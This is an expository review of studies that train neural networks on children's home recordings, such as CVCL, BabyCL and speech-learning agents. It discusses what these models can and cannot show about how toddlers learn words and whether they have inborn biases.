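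A second network, the decoder, receives the sequence of units and predicts the next one. It learns as a language model does, but from fragments of sound instead of words. After enough examples of "banana", it can predict the rest of the word from the opening sounds. The third part is a dictionary of words the decoder has learned to predict. A word enters the agent's vocabulary once the decoder has confidently predicted at least 90% of its duration on each of 15 occasions. The researchers ran this test every week on speech from the following week, which the agent had not yet been trained on.

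The agent received the speech in the order it was spoken. The researchers gave it two hours of speech a day at the start, when babies sleep a lot, and raised this to eight hours by the age of 14 months. They also kept the decoder's learning slow at first because they assumed that the sound units have to settle before words can be learned from them.

Training a network on speech in order, rather than shuffled, can cause catastrophic forgetting. Every example changes the network's values, so a week of talk about a new baby can overwrite what it learned from earlier talk about the beach. To counter this, Raviv and colleagues used replay as a stand-in for the consolidation of memory during sleep. After each day's speech, the agent trained again on samples from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen.

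The agent trained on the recordings of one child, called Coral in the study, had units for most English phonemes after 10 to 12 months of simulated time. By about 15 months it had units for 38 of 39, missing only the rare sound in the middle of "measure". The standard was fairly lenient, since a phoneme counted as learned when 30% of its occurrences fell into units used mostly for that phoneme. The other seven agents learned 36 to 38 phonemes each. By 24 months, Coral's agent had learned nearly all of the 649 words the researchers took from the CDI, and thousands of words in total.

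### Less speech and less replay

Raviv and colleagues repeated the training with only part of Coral's daily speech. With 10% of it, roughly 400 hours over the whole period, the agent learned none of the CDI words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80 of them, and with 70% it learned about nine tenths as many as with all the speech. The cuts affected rarer words more, and with half the speech the agent learned less than a fifth of the full vocabulary.

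CVCL learned some words from 61 hours, so 400 hours is enough to learn at least some words. But CVCL's input was already divided into words, while the agent first had to find regularities in sound. The agent's test also required 15 confident predictions of each word. The results show how much speech this design needs, which may be very different from how much a child needs.

Replay mattered about as much as the amount of speech. An agent that heard each day's speech only once, or went through no more than five days' worth of speech for each new day, struggled to learn words. Results levelled off at 25 to 30 days' worth. But agents with less replay also train for fewer steps. The researchers don't report a version that repeated only the current day's speech an equal number of times, a comparison that would show whether the benefit comes from revisiting earlier days.

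This much replay is also hard to imagine in a child. If a child hears eight hours of speech in a day, 25 exposures mean one pass through the new speech and 24 equally long rounds of replay, or 192 hours of speech in a night. A sleeping brain would have to replay speech much faster than people say it, or be very selective about what it replays.

Raviv and colleagues trained the agent on synthetic speech instead of the original sound from the homes. They transcribed the recordings with software and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud, using eight female voices for each home. One voice was modelled on the mother's and used for 30% of the speech. This process removed background noise, echoes, fathers' voices and the speakers' real intonation, along with any speech the software had missed. Judging by Lavechin and colleagues' results with real home recordings, the agent would probably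 have done much worse with the original sound.

The vocabulary test also used the transcripts. It started a new segment wherever the transcript marked the beginning of a word, so it measured whether the agent could predict a word to its end, not whether the agent had found where the word began. The agent had no vision, so it could learn that "banana" is likely to follow "do you want a" but could not connect the word with a fruit.

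### One chronological pass through Sam's recordings

*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on SAYCam in the order Sam lived it, using pictures and written words rather than sound. The researchers, including Brenden Lake, who helped develop CVCL, were responding to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. He argues that hundreds of passes through shuffled data make models like CVCL useless for drawing conclusions about how people learn.

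The BabyCL model uses the same utterances as CVCL and the same objective for matching them with frames. It adds two visual tasks that need no words. In one, the model matches two altered versions of the same frame. For the other, a program divides the video into events of about three minutes, and the model identifies which event a frame belongs to. BabyCL also keeps one store of past video and another of past frame-utterance pairs, and trains on samples from both as new footage comes in.

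The researchers compared it with versions of CVCL on the original test with four frames from Sam's videos. The last column estimates how many questions each model could answer without guessing, assuming it guessed on the rest.

| Training | Accuracy | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL, in order, one training step for each new batch | 27.5% | 3% |
| CVCL, in order, with about as much training as BabyCL | 36.4% | 15% |
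| BabyCL, in order | 43.4% | 25% |
| CVCL, shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3% | 43% |

CVCL's usual method learned almost nothing from a single pass. Replay helped, and BabyCL did better still, though it remained well below the shuffled version. BabyCL also got visual training that the other models lacked, so the comparison can't show how much dividing the video into events contributed. Better vision seems to account for a large part of the gain. Jiang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each model's image embeddings, and it identified 46% of Sam's labelled frames with BabyCL and 29% with CVCL plus replay.

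BabyCL's single pass also allowed repetition. Each recording entered training once, in order, but the model could return to it repeatedly through a video store that held as much as 60% of the whole stream. When the researchers cut the store to a fifth of that size, accuracy in the best run fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, only a percentage point above CVCL with replay. They acknowledge that the stores are large. A child surely doesn't keep most of what she has seen in a form she can watch again.

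The results answer part of Bowers's criticism. A model can learn some words from Sam's recordings without shuffling the data, but so far it learns fewer than with shuffling and still needs plenty of repetition. Order may matter less for other kinds of learning. Aw and colleagues' model, which predicts motion, performed almost as well when it was trained on one child's video only once and in order of the child's age.

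### How closely the agents followed the children

Because Raviv and colleagues' agents learn in simulated days, their vocabulary growth can be compared with a child's month by month. Parents filled in the CDI, a vocabulary checklist, every month, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of words each child understood. Coral understood 97 words at 12 months, and the curve predicts 632 by 24 months. The children understood half the words on the checklist at ages ranging from about 12 to 22 months.

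The researchers compared the ages at which each child and its agent reached 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the checklist. These ages differed by 22 days on average. In a news report for the Russian science site N + 1, Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) wrote that the agents' vocabulary growth matched that of real children almost exactly.

But the researchers had used each child's vocabulary curve to set up that child's agent. They adjusted the number of training steps for each hour of speech so that the agent would complete about 100,000 steps, enough for its sound units to settle, by the age at which the child understood 50 words. If $H$ is the number of hours of speech up to that age and $X$ is the number of daily exposures including replay, the number of steps per hour is

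$$U = \frac{100{,}000}{H \cdot X}$$

Suppose one child understood 50 words after 1,000 hours of speech, another did so after 2,000, and both children's agents get 25 exposures. The first agent makes four training steps per hour of speech and the second makes two, so the slower child's agent updates half as often.

The researchers also set the decoder's learning to speed up at the age when the child knew about half the words. They then tried four amounts of replay for each child and kept the one that gave the best match. With settings chosen this way, it isn't surprising that agents and children reached half of the checklist at similar ages.

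Raviv and colleagues interpret the three settings as differences between the children, which combine with differences in what they heard. That is possible, but the settings would also reflect anything else that made one child's curve differ from another's, such as how generously parents tick words. One child's parents reported more than 150 words at eight months.

The steepness of the curves was harder to reproduce. The agents tended to start a little later than the children and then learn somewhat faster. Part of the comparison also relies on extrapolation, because parents reported comprehension only up to 16 months, and three of the eight agents had only enough recordings for 14 to 20 months of training.

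### Slow at first, then much steeper

Frank and colleagues compared their word-matching models with children, without adjusting the models to any child, and found that the models' curves had different shapes from the children's. To make the comparison, they converted parents' reports into scores on the four-way choice test. They assumed that children who know a word pick the right picture and that the rest guess, so if 40% of children know a word, the expected score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25, or 55%. They did this for 40 of the test words, using thousands of CDI reports for American children between 8 and 30 months old.

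They then converted the models' training data into months of a child's experience. The full dataset equals about seven months, and the best model trained on all of it scored 81.6% on the full test. Children have had more experience than that by 12 months, but they recognise few of the words. During the second year their scores rise far more steeply than the models' scores do at any point.

On the harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, Frank and colleagues again found that children's scores rose much more steeply with age than the models' scores rose with data. The best model scored 48%. The test gives each child questions suited to their level, so the researchers used ability estimates for 145 children to calculate how those children would have scored on all the questions.

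The models' early lead over babies comes from an unfair comparison. The best model started with an encoder trained on internet images, so it only had to learn which words went with things it could already tell apart. Frank and colleagues also warn that the models' curves are not developmental curves. Each point comes from separate models that went through their data 20 times in random order, so the curves show how performance varies with the amount of training data.

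The children's curve can understate what the youngest children know. Infants may understand words before their parents notice, and in laboratory tests they show traces of understanding from about six months. For older toddlers, the checklist records only the words they say, so it misses words they understand but don't yet use. These missed words could explain some of the slow start, but not the steeper growth between ages 5 and 12, because those children took the test themselves.

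### Whether later experience counts for more

Vocabulary growth can speed up sharply in the second year even if a child learns at a constant rate. A common analogy treats each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop, with all drops the same size. The child has learned the word when its bucket is full. If most buckets are medium-sized, many will fill at about the same time, and the number of known words will rise quickly.

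Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, asked whether the drops do get bigger. Frank used repeated CDI reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model Frank fitted, the probability $p$ that a child says a word at the age of $t$ months depends on the child's learning efficiency $\xi$ and the word's difficulty $\delta$. Leaving out a constant, the formula is

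$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \xi + \kappa\,\log\frac{t}{18} - \delta$$

The exponent $\kappa$ describes how quickly evidence builds up with age. If it is 1, every month of experience counts equally, and if it is higher, later months count for more.

The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five groups of children. If a child has a 25% chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 20 months would be 27% with an exponent of 1 and 53% with an exponent of 11.5. When Frank fixed the exponent at 1, the model predicted that children would learn the words on the checklist at ages from 5 months to 21 years.

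Frank also estimated how many times children hear a word before half of them say it, and the number fell steeply with age. A toddler may have heard "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of CHILDES, about what a three-year-old has heard, and tracked how well they predicted words from the CDI. The exponents for individual words clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. Applying the models' method to the children's data gave typical exponents of about 8 and 10 in two of the American groups, so the contrast doesn't come from using different methods for children and models.

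The same pattern appears in how the models' errors shrink. If a model has had $D$ words of training text, its average error follows the curve

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the error that no amount of data can remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants. For these models $\beta$ was about 0.32, so each doubling of the data removed about 20% of the error that remained above $E$, whether it was the first doubling or the last. When Frank calculated a similar figure for children, it rose as they got older.

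The pace of children's word learning seems to depend on something tied to age as well as on the amount of speech they hear. Their high exponents alone don't show this, because Frank's formula fixes how gradually a child goes from not knowing a word to knowing it as evidence builds up. If that change is in fact abrupt, the curves will be steep even when each hearing of a word adds the same amount of evidence. But the progress of a child who learned this way would depend heavily on how much she heard. By Frank's estimate, a child one standard deviation above the median hears 1.71 times as many words, so she would reach at 14 months what a typical child reaches at 24. In the largest American group, children one standard deviation above average in efficiency, which includes the effect of hearing more, were only about three months ahead at 24 months.

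One candidate is that children's memory and processing speed improve. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined data from many studies and found that children's recognition of spoken words improves continuously from infancy to age five, and that this improvement is closely linked to their vocabulary. A child who recognises "the dog wants the" more quickly has more attention left for the new word that follows.

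Children also get better at learning words, because they can use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. The bias Markman described against giving one thing two names and the syntactic bootstrapping Gleitman described both become more useful as a child's vocabulary grows, whether or not children are born with them.

Changes in what children hear are a less likely cause. In four collections of recordings, the amount of adult speech per hour barely changed with the child's age. Frank also cites studies in which ordering the training text from simple to difficult didn't help language models. Richer conversation as the child grows could still contribute.

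Frank suggests that accelerating returns may help explain why children need so much less data than language models. The evidence comes from curves fitted to parents' reports of what children say, and Frank notes that the numbers would also rise if children talked more in general. A more direct test would teach the same new words to children of different ages, with equal exposure.

### Why one project reports a match and the others a mismatch

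Raviv and colleagues gave their agents some changes with age that the other models lack. The amount of daily speech quadrupled during the first 14 months, and the decoder's learning rate rose on a schedule set by the child's vocabulary. Counting a word only after 15 successes also delays the start of the curve. GPT-2 and the word-matching models learned by a procedure that stayed the same throughout training, and nobody adjusted them to fit a child.

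The projects also measured word knowledge differently. An agent counts as knowing a word when it can predict the word's sound, and a word-matching model when it picks the right picture. GPT-2's knowledge of a word is a matter of degree, measured by the probability it assigns to the word in a sentence. The projects compared the agents' learning curves with reports of what children understand, and GPT-2's with reports of what children say. A model could match children on one of these measures but differ from them on another.

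Raviv and colleagues showed that a learner whose pace changes with age can follow a child's growth curve, which is compatible with Frank's view that children's learning speeds up. But the researchers imposed that change on the learner, so their result doesn't explain why children speed up.

A stronger test would use the same settings for all eight agents and check whether the speech in each home predicts which children learn words earlier. Another test would choose the settings from a child's first year and use them to predict the second year.

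## What a model's result can establish about children

To get from a learnability result to a conclusion about children, researchers need an argument with three premises:

1. The input gives the learner no help that a child's experience lacks.
2. The learner doesn't have a particular bias, B.
3. The learner acquires a particular piece of knowledge, K, from that input.

If all three are true, it is possible to acquire K without B from input like a child's. For CVCL, K might be what the word "ball" refers to, and B might be Markman's whole-object assumption.

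Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain when a conclusion drawn from a model applies to people. They call anything that makes learning more likely an "advantage", whether it is inborn or part of the environment. An experimenter takes one advantage away from a model and checks whether it still learns. If it does, people can probably learn without that advantage too, provided the model has no other important advantage over them. For example, a network that can go over its data hundreds of times might not need to assume that a new word names a whole object, even if a child who forgets much of what they hear does need that assumption.

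A model's success is stronger evidence about children when the model lacks some of the child's advantages. Suppose a model was never trained on a sentence with as many nested clauses as "I hope you remember that Ann asked the man where the dog sleeps", but can still tell that "sleep" would be wrong at the end. If it learned to do this from text alone, a child who can also see what people are talking about should be able to learn it too. Warstadt and Bowman assume here that seeing can help learning but can't hinder it.

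People can usually draw on their senses, interaction with others and the speaker's tone of voice. Language models usually have far more text, much of it edited and punctuated, as well as greater numerical precision and working memory. Training a model on only as much language as a child receives removes its advantage in quantity, but researchers can still unintentionally give it other kinds of help.

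### What the child puts into the recordings

Sam's camera recorded what he turned towards, and his parents often talked about what he was doing. CVCL therefore learned from data that Sam's choices had shaped, although it did not select any of that data itself.

Choosing what to ask about could greatly reduce the number of examples a child needs. Suppose 1,000 vessels are lined up from narrowest to widest, and a child wants to know where cups end and bowls begin. If she chooses which vessels to ask about, she can find the boundary in ten questions by halving the remaining range each time. A learner who hears the vessels named in random order would need about 670 names, on average, to locate it as exactly. But someone who watches the child ask her ten questions also learns where the boundary is, and a model trained on head-camera footage is in the same position as that observer.

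Chen Yu, who ran the early cross-situational experiments with Linda Smith, has found that children's choices help them learn words. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes a study in which Yu and colleagues tracked the eyes of toddlers and parents as they read a picture book. The children's own pointing did more than their parents' pointing to organise attention and reduce uncertainty about what a word meant. Children also learned words more efficiently when they led. Yu says that "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from."

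A bias that a child has and the model lacks could still help the model by affecting what the child's camera records. A toddler who is inclined to treat things as whole objects may pick up a ball and hold it close, so that it fills the frame while her father says "ball". The evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Orhan and Lake's vision encoders learned about as much from adults' head cameras as from children's, which suggests that the child's choices add little to learning what things look like. But the adults in Yurovsky and colleagues' experiment learned more from a series of unclear naming moments when the footage came from a camera on the child's forehead, so the child's choices may matter more for learning names.

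The child learns from this same experience, so I think the footage is no richer than what she gets. But because a child with B may have produced the footage, the conclusion has to be narrower: a learner can do without B when it learns from such footage.

The kind of bias also matters. If toddlers see one object at a time because their arms are short and they like new things, the bias comes from their bodies and preferences, rather than from a rule about what words mean, as Markman proposed. A child's choices also suit the gaps in her own knowledge. A model trained on Sam's recordings has to learn from whatever interested Sam, though it might have learned more from something else.

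### What the researchers add

Transcripts help a model more directly because they are already divided into words. Even the agents that Raviv and colleagues trained on sound had some help of this kind. The researchers synthesised each stretch of speech, had software transcribe it, and tried again, up to five times, if the transcription differed too much from the intended text. The agents were therefore trained only on speech that a trained recogniser could transcribe with reasonable accuracy.

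One defence of training CVCL on transcripts, which already divide speech into words, is that a child who has learned to pick out words faces roughly the same problem as the model, and she also hears which words the speaker stresses. This is reasonable if the knowledge in question is the meaning of a word whose sound the child already recognises, but the result is then not evidence of how she came to recognise it.

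Training methods also contain assumptions. Vong and Lake randomly cropped the video frames and sometimes mirrored them, which in effect teaches a model that a mirrored cup is still a cup. The model didn't have to discover this, which is true of cups but not of the letters b and d.

Researchers also use labelled pictures to decide when a model has trained for long enough. Frank and colleagues made 20 passes through their data and kept the version that did best on a separate set of objects. Choosing one of 20 versions can add at most log₂ 20, or 4.3, bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model 60 words. The model benefits more from the years engineers spent refining such networks by testing them on labelled photographs. A nativist can hardly object to a learning method just because it is well tuned, since evolution had much longer to tune the child's. But even a learning method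 called "generic" has been shaped by human knowledge of the task.

CVCL learned almost nothing from a single pass through its training data, and its training took 400 passes. Children may replay experiences during sleep, but nobody has shown that they do so on anything like that scale. Of all the help these models get, repetition is the most likely to be an advantage that children don't have.

### Whether the learner really lacks the bias

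Nobody programmed a whole-object rule into CVCL, but a network can favour a conclusion without being programmed to. Warstadt and Bowman note that some critics consider the biases of neural networks too strong for this kind of research, and cite Baroni's essay *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021).

Researchers can measure a model's bias toward one kind of rule over another. Bazin and colleagues describe a test in which a model learns from examples that fit two rules at once, such as "the word 'the' comes before 'a'" and "the main verb ends in '-ing'". The model is then tested on sentences that fit only one of the rules, and its answers show which rule it follows. Most entries in the first BabyLM competition tended to follow rules about the surface of the sentence rather than rules about its grammar.

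The same method would work for word meanings. A researcher could teach a network a new name for a red cup that always stands on a tray, then offer it a blue cup, a red ball and an empty tray. If it reliably chose the blue cup before it had learned any other words, it would have something like a whole-object bias, even if its designers hadn't intended one. Failing a test like this would be much stronger evidence that a model lacks such a bias than a description of its design would be.

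### Picking a picture and knowing a word

The four-way choice test shows that a model can tell a picture of a ball from pictures of three other things. Someone who knows the word "ball" also knows not to use it for an orange, understands it when the ball is in another room, and knows that it doesn't mean "round" or "throw".

Choosing the right picture for a word is weaker evidence of understanding in CVCL than in infants, even though psychologists credit infants with some understanding when they look at the right picture. Infants later ask for the ball and complain when they get the wrong one, which supports interpreting their earlier looks as understanding. CVCL only matches words to pictures, so there is no later behavior to support the same interpretation.

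A more serious difficulty is that K has to be the knowledge that B was supposed to explain. Markman wanted to explain why a child takes "cup" to mean the cup and not its handle, its colour or the act of drinking. A test with pictures of a cup, a dog, a car and a staircase can't detect any of those mistakes, because a model that linked "cup" only to handles would still pick the right picture. CVCL's above-chance results on plain white backgrounds rule out the idea that it linked "cup" only to kitchens, but they don't show that it linked the word to the whole cup.

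### Why success and failure don't weigh the same

If B is necessary, every learner without it will fail. One genuine success without B is enough to refute the claim that it is necessary, but no number of failures can prove it, because a better learner might still succeed.

If V-JEPA2 had been the only video model trained on BabyView, its poor physical predictions might have suggested that the footage didn't contain enough information to learn how objects move, or that infants must be born with that knowledge. But Aw and colleagues' own model succeeded with the same footage, which ruled out the first explanation and weakened the case for the second.

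A model's failure can be weak evidence that B is necessary. Suppose that today's methods are so poor that a model would fail nine times in ten even if B were unnecessary, and that it would always fail if B were necessary. A failure then multiplies the odds that B is necessary by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Failure is stronger evidence when the model has at least as many advantages as a child, but Warstadt and Bowman point out that it is much easier to take advantages away from a model than to give it everything a child has. They conclude that these experiments are better suited to refuting nativist claims than to supporting them.

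A model that succeeds without a built-in bias does not show that children lack that bias because, as Warstadt and Bowman stress, a bias can be present without being necessary. An individual born with useful knowledge has a head start over one who must learn it, so evolution might build in even things that experience could teach. In *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), Tal Linzen asks both whether a learner can manage without a proposed constraint and whether having it helps. CVCL addresses only the first question.

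People often infer that knowledge is inborn because learning seems impossible without it. A model that succeeds without a built-in bias removes that reason for believing children have the bias. Baroni quotes Linzen as saying that if a simulation shows there is plenty of data for learning something, "maybe there's nothing to explain!" The claim that children have the bias then needs direct support, for example from experiments with infants who know very few words.

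Bazin and colleagues distinguish models that serve as a proof of concept, an idea they credit to a 2024 paper by Eva Portelance and Masoud Jasbi, from more ambitious models meant to reverse-engineer the child, which should perform the same computations as a child does. CVCL is a proof of concept. Frank and colleagues say much the same of their own models, and suggest that any resemblance to children probably comes from the structure of the problem and not from a shared way of solving it.

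### Controlled rearing

Warstadt and Bowman begin with the story that Frederick II, the thirteenth-century Holy Roman Emperor, had children raised without hearing any language to find out which one they would speak. Such experiments are unethical, and researchers can't use another species instead. "There's no animal model of language," the Harvard computational linguist Isabel Papadimitriou told Quanta Magazine (2025). She added that language models are the first thing researchers can intervene on in experiments.

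In controlled rearing, researchers train two copies of a model on inputs that differ in one respect and compare the results. This is a stronger use of these models than the learnability argument alone, because both copies get the same transcripts, cropped images and number of passes. This help can't explain a difference between the copies, although it can affect how large the difference is.

The comparison depends on its controls, such as the matched set of unaligned utterances that Frank and colleagues removed, or the captions that Lin and colleagues shuffled to vary alignment alone. Researchers also need several runs from different random starting values, and a model that has learned enough for a change to show. If both copies perform at chance, their equal scores can't show whether the input made a difference.

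Even a well-controlled comparison shows the effect on only one kind of learner. Wrong captions harmed Lin and colleagues' contrastive model far less than their generative one, so testing only one of them would have led to the wrong general conclusion about how much misleading talk a learner can tolerate. An effect that appears in several quite different model designs is better evidence of what might happen in a child.

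*A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) proposes treating language models much as biologists treat laboratory animals. Researchers choose a topic, check that the model has the basic abilities it needs, and confirm that it reproduces known results from experiments with people. After these checks, they run new simulations and turn the results into predictions about children. The paper tries this on pairs such as "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". The predictions are hypotheses that someone still has to test on children.

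Controlled rearing could also help address the objection about Sam's choices. A researcher could train one model on a child's head-camera video and another on video of the same moments from a wall camera. A gap between the models' performance would give an idea of how much the child's viewpoint contributes, although the wall camera would still record conversations that the child had started.

### Where the researchers disagree

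The main groups draw conclusions that sound further apart than they are.

| Researchers | Conclusion | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Vong and Lake | Fairly generic networks can link words to objects using any of three children's recordings | Transcribed words and vision trained on the same child's video |
| Frank and colleagues | Cross-situational learning works for common nouns, but only with strong vision | Transcribed words and, in the best model, vision trained on internet images |
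| Lin and colleagues | Current methods fail to learn from the loosely matched sights and speech that infants learn from | Transcribed words, with vision and language trained on children's recordings |
| Raviv and colleagues | Everyday speech has enough structure for learning sounds and words, given suitable learning mechanisms | Clean synthetic speech, replay and settings fitted to each child |
| Markman | Children need constraints on what words can mean | Assumptions about whole objects, kinds and names |

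Lin and colleagues and Frank and colleagues are overlapping teams, with Michael Frank and Alvin Tan on both. Their main uncertainty is about vision. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn the necessary visual abilities or partly inherit them. Lin and colleagues suspect that better methods could get much more out of the same footage, and have set up a public competition to find out. Entrants may use only 863 hours of BabyView, even to train the vision encoder. If they come much closer to models trained on the web, that would settle a good part of the question, and the organisers will take it as evidence that the main obstacle is the learning method rather than the amount of data.

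Another factual question is whether children have Markman's constraints when they learn their first words. No model's result can establish this, because the question is about what is in the child's mind.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call a bias. Frank and colleagues say that their results underline the classic arguments about whole objects and shape, because a good vision encoder already groups the world in roughly that way. Someone on Markman's side could call this a whole-object bias and an opponent could call it ordinary vision, but both would expect the same experimental results. They would disagree on substance only if one of them held that the preference applies specifically to words. There is little reason to think it does if a child treats a cup as one thing when she reaches for it as well as when she hears its name.

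Raviv and colleagues' work raises the same problem. They call their agent's replay, learning rate and frequency of updates "nature", and the recordings "nurture". A nativist could agree that everyday speech is sufficient "when coupled with appropriate learning mechanisms", because nativists have always thought that children have such mechanisms. The dispute is over whether those mechanisms include knowledge of language itself. The agent's success was also limited to sounds and words, while nativists care most about grammar.

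The debate over whether grammar is inborn has often relied on much larger models. *Language Is More Than Text* (2023) describes how critics of inborn grammar point to the fluency of large language models, while its defenders point to the models' mistakes. Neither kind of evidence fits the argument well, because the fluent models had far more text than any child, and the mistakes could come from having nothing but text. Futrell and Mahowald, in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), take the middle position that these models aren't a complete theory of language, but linguists can learn a great deal from them.

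### What carries over to artificial learners

The learnability argument applies more easily to machines than to children. An engineer who wants a system to learn names from video doesn't need it to learn the way children do, and one working system proves that the task is possible without any component that system lacks. Using labelled test sets and hundreds of passes through the data doesn't weaken this result, as long as both are available when the system has to learn.

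The finding most likely to carry over is that a learner needs either well-matched data or a good way to find the well-matched part. Cameras on glasses and robots record much the same clutter as a toddler's camera. Lin and colleagues cite a test on which models correctly answered only 24% to 52% of questions about such footage. They think future systems will have to connect words with actions and their effects, as well as use social cues.

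A model's failures are weaker evidence about children than its successes. If a small network does poorly after training on a few hundred hours of video, a larger network or a better method might still learn more from the same video.

Robots may eventually allow an experiment that recordings can't, because a robot can decide where to look and what to pick up. Researchers could let one robot explore a home, train an identical system on the first one's recordings alone, and compare the two to see how much of the benefit comes from making the choices and how much from watching the results. Yu is helping to lead a new $30 million research centre, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that will study robots living and working alongside people in places such as homes, cafes and a museum.
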